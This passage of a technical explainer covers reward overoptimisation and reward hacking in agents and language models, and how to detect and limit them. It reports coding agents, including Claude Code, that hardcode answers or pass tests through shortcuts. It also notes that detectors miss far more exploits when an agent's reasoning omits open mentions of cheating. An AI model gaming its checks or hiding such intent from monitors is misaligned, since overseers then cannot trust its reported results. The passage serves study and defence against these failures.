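Mild optimisation raises the true average to a peak of about 0.149. At $\beta = 1$ the true average is slightly below its starting value, although the average score is seven times higher. At $\beta = 0.5$ the agent does damage in most of its runs, but a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

The collapse is sudden because the reweighting is exponential. The reference policy produces one flawed run for every hundred good ones, and the target multiplies that ratio by $e^{4/\beta}$. This factor is about 7 at $\beta = 2$ and about 3,000 at $\beta = 0.5$. Flawed runs outnumber good ones once $\beta$ falls below 0.87.

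### Why a low average error is no guarantee

The same thing can happen with any signal that is accurate only on average. Let $\varepsilon$ be the signal's average absolute error over the reference policy's runs. A kind of run with probability $p$ contributes $p$ times its error to that average, so its error can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. With $\varepsilon = 0.006$ and $p = 0.001$, it can be 6, the error for the flawed runs above.

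An agent that is free to choose any behaviour chooses the one with the highest score, even if that behaviour used to be rare. A signal with average error $\varepsilon$ can therefore rank a bad run first, however small $\varepsilon$ is, if that run is rare enough. The agent's regret, the gap between its true value and the best policy's, can then be as large as the task allows.

A small average error can cause a failure only if the data hardly covers some bad run and training can make that run common. If every possible run had a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ in the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ would limit the error on any single run to $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$, and the highest-scoring policy would fall short of the best one by at most twice that amount. A sufficiently accurate signal would then be safe. But an agent with three choices at each of 200 steps has about $10^{95}$ possible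 sequences of actions, and at least one of them must have a probability below $10^{-95}$. No realistic dataset makes the average error small enough to guarantee that the signal isn't seriously wrong about any of them.

A KL penalty improves the guarantee because it limits how much more common any run can become. If training multiplies no run's probability by more than some factor, the average error can't grow by more than that factor. In the example, the largest factor is 11.3 at $\beta = 2$, so the average error rises from 0.006 to 0.068. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 931 and the error is 5.6. In general the factor is at most

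$$e^{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})/\beta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. Halving $\beta$ squares this limit, so a slightly weaker penalty can demand a far more accurate signal.

A limit on KL divergence from the reference policy can fail when errors in the score have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then reach arbitrarily high scores with a KL divergence close to zero, while doing no better than the reference policy on the true objective.

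For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million runs. Raising their share to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and requires a KL divergence of about 0.08. Errors above a million are rarer still, but raising their share to 0.001% also adds at least 10 and requires a KL divergence of only 0.00015. If the error were normally distributed, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of 50.

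Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound if the error has light tails and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. The example with flawed runs has no extreme scores, but its errors occur only in bad runs, which is enough to make the agent fail.

To see which case applies in practice, they sampled scores from two open reward models for text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But they think the errors are probably not independent of the true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked so far.

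### Gain, peak and decline

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from text models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective, because it would have been too expensive to collect enough human labels to trace how the true score changes as optimisation increases. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised replies against a small model and scored the results with the large one.

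They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ selection generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Reinforcement learning trains the policy itself. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score changed by

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{bon}} - b_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}} \ln d).$$

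In both formulas, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly that gain turns into a loss. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain for best-of-$n$ is $d(1 - 0.25d)$. It peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, where the KL divergence is 4 and $n$ is about 148. The gain then falls slowly at first, to 0.95 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 0.66 at $n = 60{,}000$. It reaches zero at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million replies.

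For reinforcement learning, the formula puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same improvement, and also more before the decline began. A KL divergence of 4 therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The two methods look more alike when compared at equal scores from the small reward model.

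The true score can fall only if the scoring errors get worse as replies move away from the ones in the training data. Random noise in the scoring can't explain the decline, because more selection would then always help. In the earlier example of best and worst runs, luck accounted for half of an extreme result, but the other half was a real gain.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately a reward model judged replies unlike those it was trained on. They called a reply supported if a model of the reward model's training data treated each of its words or word fragments as a possible continuation. The reward model compared replies the policy produced during training with replies from the original policy. It picked the better reply 75.9% of the time when the replies were supported and 58.1%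 when they were not, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported replies grew as the policy's training went on.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more labels reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

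### What later work added and revised

The 2022 study had no clear formula for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. Their model assumes that the true values of possible replies are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can gain more than

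$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ replies, and the best of many normally distributed values rises very slowly with their number. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain.

Even in the most favourable case, $p = 1$, 360 comparisons support a KL divergence of at most 6.6, and 300,000 support at most 13.3. About 830 times as much data therefore only doubles the useful KL divergence and raises the limit on the gain by about 40%.

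Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true objective and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the best achievable gain closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$), but $\ln M$ fitted about as well (0.990), as it did in several other settings. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The evidence is therefore stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. They selected among replies from a fixed policy and haven't yet tested the formula on trained policies or human labels.

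The 2022 study found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. In a second revision, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found cases where training with a more accurate judge produced a worse policy. The policies wrote stories, a judge repeatedly chose between pairs of new stories, and the researchers used a direct objective to train the policy on those choices. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters rated the policies.

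Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately, at every size tested. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating. One policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. By that stage, a policy trained with an untrained judge of the same size was rated 542.

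This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods. The 32-billion-parameter judge was also the kind that answers immediately, so it may share preferences with the judges that did best. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Even so, high accuracy on fixed examples evidently doesn't guarantee good training, as the robot experiments by Tien's team also showed.

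### Overoptimisation without a reward model

A direct objective such as DPO has no separate reward model for the agent to exploit, but its results can also peak and then decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

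With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many of the models with a small $\beta$ performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) declined almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other losses, and showed little or no decline with the largest model (6.9 billion parameters). The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

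Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to behaviour that no preference pair covers. The direct loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two labelled runs have changed relative to each other. Suppose an agent can take action A, B or C, and the reference policy takes them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has labelled C. The loss is lowest whenever the probabilities of A and B have changed from the reference policy by the same factor. The reference policy itself meets this condition, but so does a policy that takes A and B 5% of the time each and C 90% of the time, even though the labels contain no information about whether C is any good.

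Training can reach such a solution in practice. The team built a small tree of decisions with three actions at each point and trained on a single preference pair. All three losses moved substantial probability to runs outside the pair and made even the preferred run less likely. PREFINE's imitation term guards against this drop in the preferred run's probability.

The reference policy in the loss might seem to prevent this drift. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why it often doesn't. Near the start of training, the loss for a pair is approximately

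$$\ln 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The middle term pushes the agent towards the preferred run, and the last term resists large changes. If the pairs come from the current policy, the last term has the same average effect on training as a KL penalty. But the pairs in a fixed dataset come from the reference policy. As the agent moves away from that policy, the last term limits changes only for the kinds of run in the dataset, so other kinds can become more likely. Collecting new runs between rounds, as Preference Goal Tuning does, should reduce this problem.

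The explanation isn't settled. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and others in which performance declined more when training on fixed data than on fresh data, but the coverage and quality of the data could not convincingly explain the gap. Distance from the reference policy isn't always harmful. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) adjusted $\beta$ separately for each pair, allowing larger changes on some pairs than on others, and got better results on chat benchmarks than with a fixed $\beta$.

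### Exploitation or overfitting

This decline is arguably a kind of overfitting rather than exploitation. In the earlier examples of exploitation, the agent found runs that the signal scored too highly. With a direct objective, the agent can drift towards behaviour that nobody judged even if every label is correct. Rafailov's team says that exploiting a reward isn't well defined for these methods and that the causes of the decline may differ.

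The decline can begin during the first pass over the data, before the model has seen any pair twice, whereas ordinary overfitting usually comes from memorising examples over many passes. The usual check, how accurately a model's implicit scores classify preference pairs, is also unreliable. Within each model size, this accuracy had no clear relation to the quality of the models' summaries. The released code for Preference Goal Tuning chooses a latent goal by its held-out loss, and this result is another reason to run the agent before trusting that choice.

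The distinction affects what data a developer should collect. More careful labels help if the signal scored some runs wrongly, but they give no information about actions that appear in none of the compared pairs.

### From single replies to whole runs

All the curves above come from language models that write a single reply. The same general pattern occurs in agents, as in the spinning robot arm example, but the peak is probably in a different place because an agent's actions change the situations it meets.

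Small changes add up in both settings. Moving a choice from 50/50 to 60/40 adds a KL divergence of 0.02, so 200 such choices add about 4, the same as at the peak in the best-of-$n$ example. A long reply, like a robot's trajectory, contains hundreds of small choices. But a robot that approaches a cup slightly differently may then see it from an angle missing from the reward model's training data, even if each movement is ordinary.

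Some of the methods and proofs don't transfer directly either. Best-of-$n$ would require an agent to complete $n$ runs and keep one, which is impossible once it has broken the cup or placed the order. The proof by Kwa's team for language models and the theory of DPO both assume a deterministic environment.

Tuning only a latent goal leaves the policy frozen, so the agent can produce only the mixtures of runs that some goal leads to. If no goal makes flawed runs common, they stay rare however strong the optimisation, but if one does, a small change to the goal might be enough to make them common. Zhao's team mostly used the game's reward both to train and to test its Minecraft agents, so those tests can't show which is the case.

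### Fewer ways to succeed

Strong optimisation can also make an agent's behaviour less varied, even if the signal is accurate. Suppose two routes to the same goal are equally common and score 1.0 and 0.9. The target gives the first route 55% of the runs at $\beta = 0.5$, but 88% at $\beta = 0.05$. The agent loses little while the first route stays open, but if something blocks it, the agent may have no practised alternative. Less varied runs give raters fewer useful differences to compare in the next round.

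In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in language-model agents that solve multi-step tasks. The tasks were shopping in WebShop, navigating and handling objects in BabyAI, and changing a puzzle's rules in BabaIsAI. The labels came from the environments' own results, so no faulty judge was involved.

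The simpler measure of variety divides the number of distinct successful routes by the number of runs. An agent that succeeds by three routes in ten runs scores 0.3. A second measure gives less weight to routes the agent rarely uses. If it succeeds seven times by one route and once by another in ten runs, it scores 0.2 on the first measure and 0.15 on the second.

Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) returns to points partway through successful runs and has a stronger model try other actions from there. When several of these branches succeed, ordinary DPO doesn't specify how to divide probability among them. DDO sets a target that weakens the reference policy's bias toward some branches without removing it. If the reference policy takes two successful branches in a ratio of 4 to 1, DDO aims for 2 to 1. It still trains the agent to prefer successful branches to failed ones.

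The table gives averages over the three benchmarks. DPO and DDO used the same branches, and the reference policy had learned by imitating successful runs.

| Policy | Success rate | Distinct successful routes per run | Same, with less weight on rare routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

DPO raised the agent's success rate slightly but made its behaviour less varied, while DDO increased both success and variety. To test whether variety was useful, Ko and colleagues took successful BabyAI runs, replaced one action in each with a different valid one, and let the agent continue. The DDO agent still completed the task in 75.2% of cases, compared with 69.7% for the DPO agent.

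DPO did not always reduce variety, and the loss could be partly reversed. When the team trained one model on four BabyAI tasks together, DPO slightly increased both measures. On the three benchmarks, making the DPO agent choose its actions more randomly at test time raised its number of distinct routes per run from 0.31 to 0.39, while its success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. The trained policy had therefore kept much of its variety, but the extra randomness didn't raise its success rate to DDO's.

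## Testing whether a measured gain is real

Real improvement and exploitation both raise the score an agent was trained on, so a developer can't use that score to distinguish them. The first rule is to measure the adapted agent with something that did not supply the labels. For example, people can judge the test runs if a game's reward ranked the training runs, or a script can check the final state of the files or objects if a vision-language model did the ranking.

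### The limit of the Minecraft results

In most of PGT's Minecraft tests, Zhao and colleagues used the simulator's reward both to rank the training runs and to score the tuned agent. They usually counted any run with a reward above zero as a success. The gains show that the tuned agents earn more of this reward, but not whether an agent found a way to earn it without doing the task. The reward is probably close to the aim for mining obsidian, but it can differ more from the aim in tasks scored by an amount, such as collecting wood.

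The hill-climbing test partly avoids this problem because it relied on people instead of the game's reward, although people could make the same mistakes in training and testing. The ratings also overlap. In new scenes, PGT scored 26.0 and the original agent 25.1, each with a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that PGT is truly better is about 70% in the new scenes and 83% in the familiar ones.

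Another experiment gives some indirect evidence that the gain is real. Zhao's team combined the tuned agent with a planner, a program that breaks a long job into steps, and had it craft wooden items from scratch. Success on the hardest of five items rose from 37.8% to 64.9%. The game records this result too, but an agent can't craft anything with wood it has collected and then lost.

A second measure can have the same faults as the first. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents some of the tests for each problem and hid the rest. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed all the tests, including the hidden ones, although they used shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

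The independent measure also shouldn't be used in training or in choosing which version to keep. Suppose a developer scores 20 versions on 100 runs each, and every version truly succeeds half the time. The highest-scoring version will, on average, appear about 9 percentage points better than it is. The developer should therefore score the chosen version again on new runs.

### Reading small differences

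The standard error shows how far chance typically moves a measured difference. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ from $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent runs, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

PGT's tables are based on 1,000 runs before tuning and 500 after. GROOT's success rate at collecting seagrass rose from 20.2% to 20.8%. This gain of 0.6 points is about a quarter of its standard error of 2.2 points, so it is no evidence of improvement. A developer would need about 36,000 runs of each version for a gain of this size to equal two standard errors.

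STEVE-1's success at hunting fell from 2.9% to 1.0% after tuning. With a standard error of 0.7 points, the fall is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 0.6% of the time. But the paper reports 32 such changes in familiar scenes, excluding the two tasks on which STEVE-1 never succeeded. If tuning had no effect on any of them, at least one would still look this extreme about 18% of the time. The standard error is also rough, because a rate of 1.0% means only five successes. Estimating it on the assumption that nothing changed makes the fall 2.3 standard errors. Separate results in changed scenes also show a fall, from 1% to 0.2%, so tuning probably did harm this skill.

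The real uncertainty is larger, because each condition used only three scenes. Suppose the effect of tuning varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 5 points. Choosing three scenes then adds an error of $5/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.9$ points. Combined in quadrature with the 2.2-point error for seagrass, this gives a total of about 3.6 points. More runs in the same three scenes would reduce only the 2.2-point error. Spreading 500 runs over 50 scenes would cut the error from the choice of scenes to 0.7 points.

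### Plot both scores against distance

A developer who has an independent measure can record it after every round of training, along with the signal's score and the KL divergence from the reference policy, estimated from the current agent's runs. PGT starts each round by making the previous round's goal the new reference goal. Divergence from that reference can stay small while the agent moves steadily away from its starting point, so the developer should measure divergence from the first goal.

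If the gain is real, both scores rise together and then level off. If the independent score starts to fall first, as in the overoptimisation curves, the developer can return to the version at its peak. But the peak is easy to misjudge. Suppose the independent success rate goes from 30% to 42%, then 44%, then 35%. With 100 runs per round, the fall from 44% to 35% is only 1.3 standard errors and could well be chance. With 400 runs per round, the same fall would be 2.6 standard errors.

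A plot with few points can also miss the point where exploitation begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested detectors on six language-model training runs whose judges had deliberate biases, such as favouring self-praise. Exploitation began as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. In a third run, the onset could be narrowed only to a 142-step interval, even in hindsight.

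The plot can't reveal an error that both measures share, and an average can hide a rare disaster.

### Separate the goal from what usually accompanies it

Next, the developer changes the scenes so that the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different behaviour. In the earlier example of trees beside a lake, one test scene should have trees far from water, and another should have a lake with no trees nearby. An agent that learned the right goal still walks to the trees in the first scene.

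Many scene changes don't achieve this. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes changes that leave a memorised movement correct from changes that require a new one. *CounterAlign* (2026) uses four kinds of change from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark for robot policies:

- New object appearances and reworded instructions leave the old movement correct.
- New object positions and new tasks can require a different movement.

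An agent that succeeds after the first two changes tolerates superficial differences, but it could still be replaying what it memorised. The last two changes are better tests of whether it is pursuing the goal.

Extra objects can serve the same purpose. In *CAST* (2025), a navigation robot that largely ignored its instructions could still "move between the rows of chairs", because it only had to avoid collisions. When the team put distracting objects in front of a robot arm, the arm often wavered between several plausible actions. A policy trained with more varied instructions for similar scenes succeeded twice as often.

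A low score in a changed scene doesn't prove exploitation, since the scene may be harder. Changed scenes can also be easier, as when the untuned GROOT succeeded at combat in 31.7% of runs in the original scenes and 83.4% in the changed ones. The tuned and untuned agents therefore have to run in the same changed scenes. The test also covers only the substitutes that the developer thought of, and it still needs an independent score, because an agent that exploits a game's reward may do so equally well in a new forest.

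### Let people compare runs blind

Human evaluators can catch cases the developer didn't foresee, in which the agent substitutes some other behaviour for the intended one. They watch a run by the original agent and a run by the adapted agent from the same start, in random order and without knowing which is which, and compare the two. They should also have information that the labellers lacked, such as a second camera angle, the final inventory, the full error log or the files the agent changed. Otherwise they will make the same mistakes as the labellers, such as believing that a robot hand is holding an object when it only appears to be.

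Suppose the signal ranks the adapted agent's run above the original agent's in 80% of pairs. If people with fuller information prefer the adapted agent's run about as often, the gain is probably real. If they are evenly split, or prefer the original agent's runs, the signal is rewarding something they don't value. The pairs that people and the signal rank differently are worth studying individually, because they often show what the agent has exploited.

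A small preference takes many comparisons to detect. If people prefer one agent's runs 58% of the time, a developer needs about 300 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. PGT's lead in the climbing test implies roughly that rate. Few teams will collect 300 comparisons for every task, and even that many can easily include no example of a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

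Better information doesn't help if the judge defers to the user in the transcript. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* that model judges often excused a coding agent's exploit because the user had accepted the result. Human judges could make the same mistake, so they should know in advance that the user may have been fooled.

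### Check other goals

An agent can also pass all these tests on its training task because it now does that task whatever the instruction. A robot trained to open the middle drawer should therefore also be told to open the upper one. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested robot policies this way, giving them new instructions in familiar scenes. All of them did poorly and tended to perform a task they had practised in training.

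Comparison with the original agent is again necessary, because that agent may already have ignored some instructions. If it succeeded on 60% of other goals and the adapted agent succeeds on 59%, adaptation probably did little harm. If the adapted agent succeeds on only 20% and does the training task in most of its failures, it has learned to respond to the scene rather than the goal. A drop without that pattern looks more like ordinary forgetting.

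This test is needed only when training has changed the policy's weights, so a developer who uses PGT can skip it. The test can't show whether the agent does the training task properly.

### Read the highest-scoring runs

Exploitation is easiest to find among the runs that the signal scores highest. In the earlier example, 11.2% of runs were flawed at $\beta = 1$, and each flawed run scored 5 while a good run scored 1. In a batch of 100 runs, the top 11 or so would therefore all be flawed, but a random sample of ten would miss them all 30% of the time.

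If an improvement is real, the highest-scoring runs clearly show the task done well. This was not true of the robots trained by Tien and colleagues. Their scratching robot kept the end of its arm near the itch but turned the last section of the arm in circles. To find out why a run scored high, the team calculated how much a small change in each measurement would change the learned reward. They found that the scratching robot's reward gave too much weight to the movement of two joints.

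The top runs don't contain every kind of exploitation. The wrong-drawer runs in Luo's experiment scored slightly below successes, so they would be scattered through the upper part of the ranking. Some attempts to cheat also fail. Claude Code hardcoded the answers to well-specified problems in three solutions, and at least two of those didn't pass the visible tests. It is therefore worth reading a random sample of the other runs too, and particularly any cluster of similar runs that grew during training.

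### Automatic detectors

Reading runs takes time, so researchers have tested whether language models can flag exploitation of the signal, usually called "reward hacking" in this work. Judging a detector requires both its hit rate, the share of exploiting runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate runs it flags.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models on about 5,000 items from six public datasets. About half the items were exploits. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for ways to pass a task's automatic check without solving the task as intended. They then asked GPT-5.4 to tell 3,632 successful exploits from 2,352 legitimate runs. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged each run using the task description, the transcript and the official outcome.

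| Detector | Material | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | *RH-Detect*, all items | 89 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | *RH-Detect*, all items | 90 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | *RH-Detect*, all items | 85 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | *RH-Detect*, runs with many tool calls | 66 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | *RH-Detect*, runs with many tool calls | 70 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | *Terminal Wrench*, with the agent's reasoning | 82 | 5 |
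| GPT-5.4 | *Terminal Wrench*, actions and results only | 44 | 5 |
| A language model | *BenchShield*, transcript and outcome | 35 | 62.5 |

The hit rates for *RH-Detect*, and its false-alarm rates for runs with many tool calls, are approximate values calculated from other reported figures.

Overall scores on *RH-Detect* don't show how much harder it is to detect exploits in long agent runs, because most of its examples are single answers. The four strongest models tested on all its sources had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower in runs with many tool calls. Quan and colleagues warn that these runs also differ in length, task and labelling, so tool use may not be the only cause.

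Detectors also depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Bercovich and colleagues rewrote the reasoning to remove open mentions of cheating, the hit rate fell from 82% to 62%, and it was 44% without any reasoning. The 44% figure is the most relevant to a Minecraft agent or a robot that writes no reasoning, although no one has shown that it applies to them.

In *BenchShield*, the detector did worse than guessing. The team's explanation is that a transcript shows what the agent attempted, but interpreting it also requires the grader's code, which shows which attempts could affect the score, and the outcome record, which shows whether one did. The judges in *EvilGenie* instead read the finished code, where an answer hard-coded for one test is easy to see. GPT-5 missed two of about a dozen known cases there and wrongly flagged three of roughly 300 solutions. It may have missed more,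 because Gabor and colleagues mainly reviewed solutions that at least one method had flagged.

Comparing runs makes exploits easier to detect. Deshpande and colleagues showed models 517 coding runs, either singly or in groups. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% on single runs and 63% on groups. Macro F1 penalizes both missed exploits and false alarms, and a detector that never flagged anything would score about 33%. On single runs, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most exploits, and its score rose 34 points when it saw ten runs together. A developer can do the same by giving the detector several runs of the same task by the original and adapted agents.

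Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when exploitation is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are exploits, and the detector flags 70% of exploits and 10% of legitimate runs. It flags 14 exploits and 98 legitimate runs, so only one flagged run in eight is an exploit. The flags are still useful for choosing which runs to read, since exploits are about six times as common among the flagged runs as in the whole batch.

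The total number of flags can also give an estimate of how common exploitation is. With the same two rates, a flagged share $f$ implies that a share

$$\frac{f - 0.10}{0.70 - 0.10}$$

of the runs are exploits. If adaptation raises $f$ from 11% to 17%, the estimate rises from about 2% to about 12%. But this assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same, and training may produce exploits that the detector seldom catches. The estimate therefore needs a check against a sample of the adapted agent's runs that people have labelled.

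Nearly all this evidence comes from language-model agents. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) comes closer to game agents and robots. It ran six detectors on episodes from 15 reinforcement-learning environments, and three experts labelled 2,156 of these episodes as a reference. For the larger, unlabelled set, the team counted an episode as exploitation if at least three detectors flagged it. Of the episodes that any detector flagged, 18.3% were flagged by only one or two, and these were often subtle or new kinds of exploitation. Requiring several detectors to agree leaves a developer fewer false alarms to read, but may discard new kinds of exploitation.

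## Limiting and repairing exploitation

When tests reveal exploitation, a developer can keep the agent close to behaviour that the signal scores correctly, or correct the signal. Keeping the agent close needs no new labels, but the error remains, and the agent can exploit it again if someone relaxes the limit. Correcting the signal takes more labels, and any mistakes in them carry over into the correction.

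### Penalising where the agent goes

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities, which can be a poor guide to how far behaviour has changed. Suppose a robot on a wide ledge takes 200 sideways steps, and the reference policy steps left or right with equal probability. Compare two adapted policies:

- The first steps left 60% of the time.
- The second steps left 60% of the time on odd steps and right 60% of the time on even steps.

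Both policies have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, about 4 over the run. But on average the first ends up 40 steps to the left, while the second ends where it started. The reference policy gets that far left in only about 0.3% of runs, so a reward model would have had little training data from there. An action penalty strong enough to prevent the first policy's drift would also prevent the second policy's harmless change.

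*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the policies' occupancy measures instead. An occupancy measure is the distribution of states, or of state-action pairs, that a policy visits over its runs, with later steps weighted less. On the ledge, the drifting policy's distribution of states differs greatly from the reference policy's, while the alternating policy's hardly differs.

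They also use these distributions to define exploitation. A proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy. Exploitation occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy gets. In one of their examples, average car speed is a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated while cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation breaks down when training optimises speed alone. A proxy can be reasonable by this definition and still be very wrong in states that the base policy rarely visits.

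Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on occupancy measures can guarantee a minimum gain in true reward. To see how, rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. If their correlation is $r$, the proxy $\tilde{R}$ is

$$\tilde{R} = rR + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $E$ is an error, also with a standard deviation of 1, that doesn't correlate with $R$ under the base policy. Training may raise the average of $E$, but by no more than the square root of the chi-squared divergence

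$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)},$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the occupancy measures of the trained and base policies. If the average proxy reward rises by $\Delta\tilde{R}$, the average true reward therefore rises by at least

$$\frac{\Delta\tilde{R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 4, the true gain is at least $(1.5 - 1.2)/0.8 \approx 0.4$. If the divergence is 9, the bound is about −0.4 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

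### Why the choice of divergence matters

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when training makes rare behaviour common. In the earlier example, one run in a thousand was flawed, with a score of 5 and a true value of −1, but the score and the true value still had a correlation of 0.83 over the reference policy's runs. For simplicity, the penalty here applies to whole runs instead of states.

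Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each run's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and the true average peaked at about 0.15. Under a chi-squared penalty with weight $\lambda$, the factor grows only linearly:

$$1 + \frac{R(\tau) - \bar{R}}{2\lambda},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the run's score and $\bar{R}$ the reference policy's average score. The formula holds as long as no factor is negative. At $\lambda = 0.0525$, good runs make up 95% of the total and flawed runs 5%, so the true average is 0.90.

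The penalty fails if it is too weak. At $\lambda = 0.0025$, four runs in five are flawed. If 2% of the reference policy's runs had been flawed, the score would have correlated negatively with the true value, and any optimisation of this kind would have lowered the average true value.

Laidlaw's team tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and language model training. Penalties on occupancy measures led to a higher true reward than penalties on actions in every setting. In some settings, it was hard to find an action penalty that prevented exploitation and still allowed much improvement. Chi-squared divergence was less sensitive to the weight of the penalty than KL divergence was, and often gave a higher true reward.

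The method needs an estimate of how often each policy visits each state. To get this estimate, the team trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. That may be much harder for an agent that plays Minecraft from pixels, where two forests can look quite different in ways that have nothing to do with the task.

A developer also has to know roughly how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. Because the true reward is unknown, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers every reward with a given correlation to the proxy. Training then maximises performance under the worst of them. In five environments, this gave a better worst-case reward than Laidlaw's method. The new method optimises worst-case reward directly, so this result is weaker evidence about the reward a developer has in mind. The paper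 also reports that good results depend on accurate occupancy estimates.

### Staying where the signal has data

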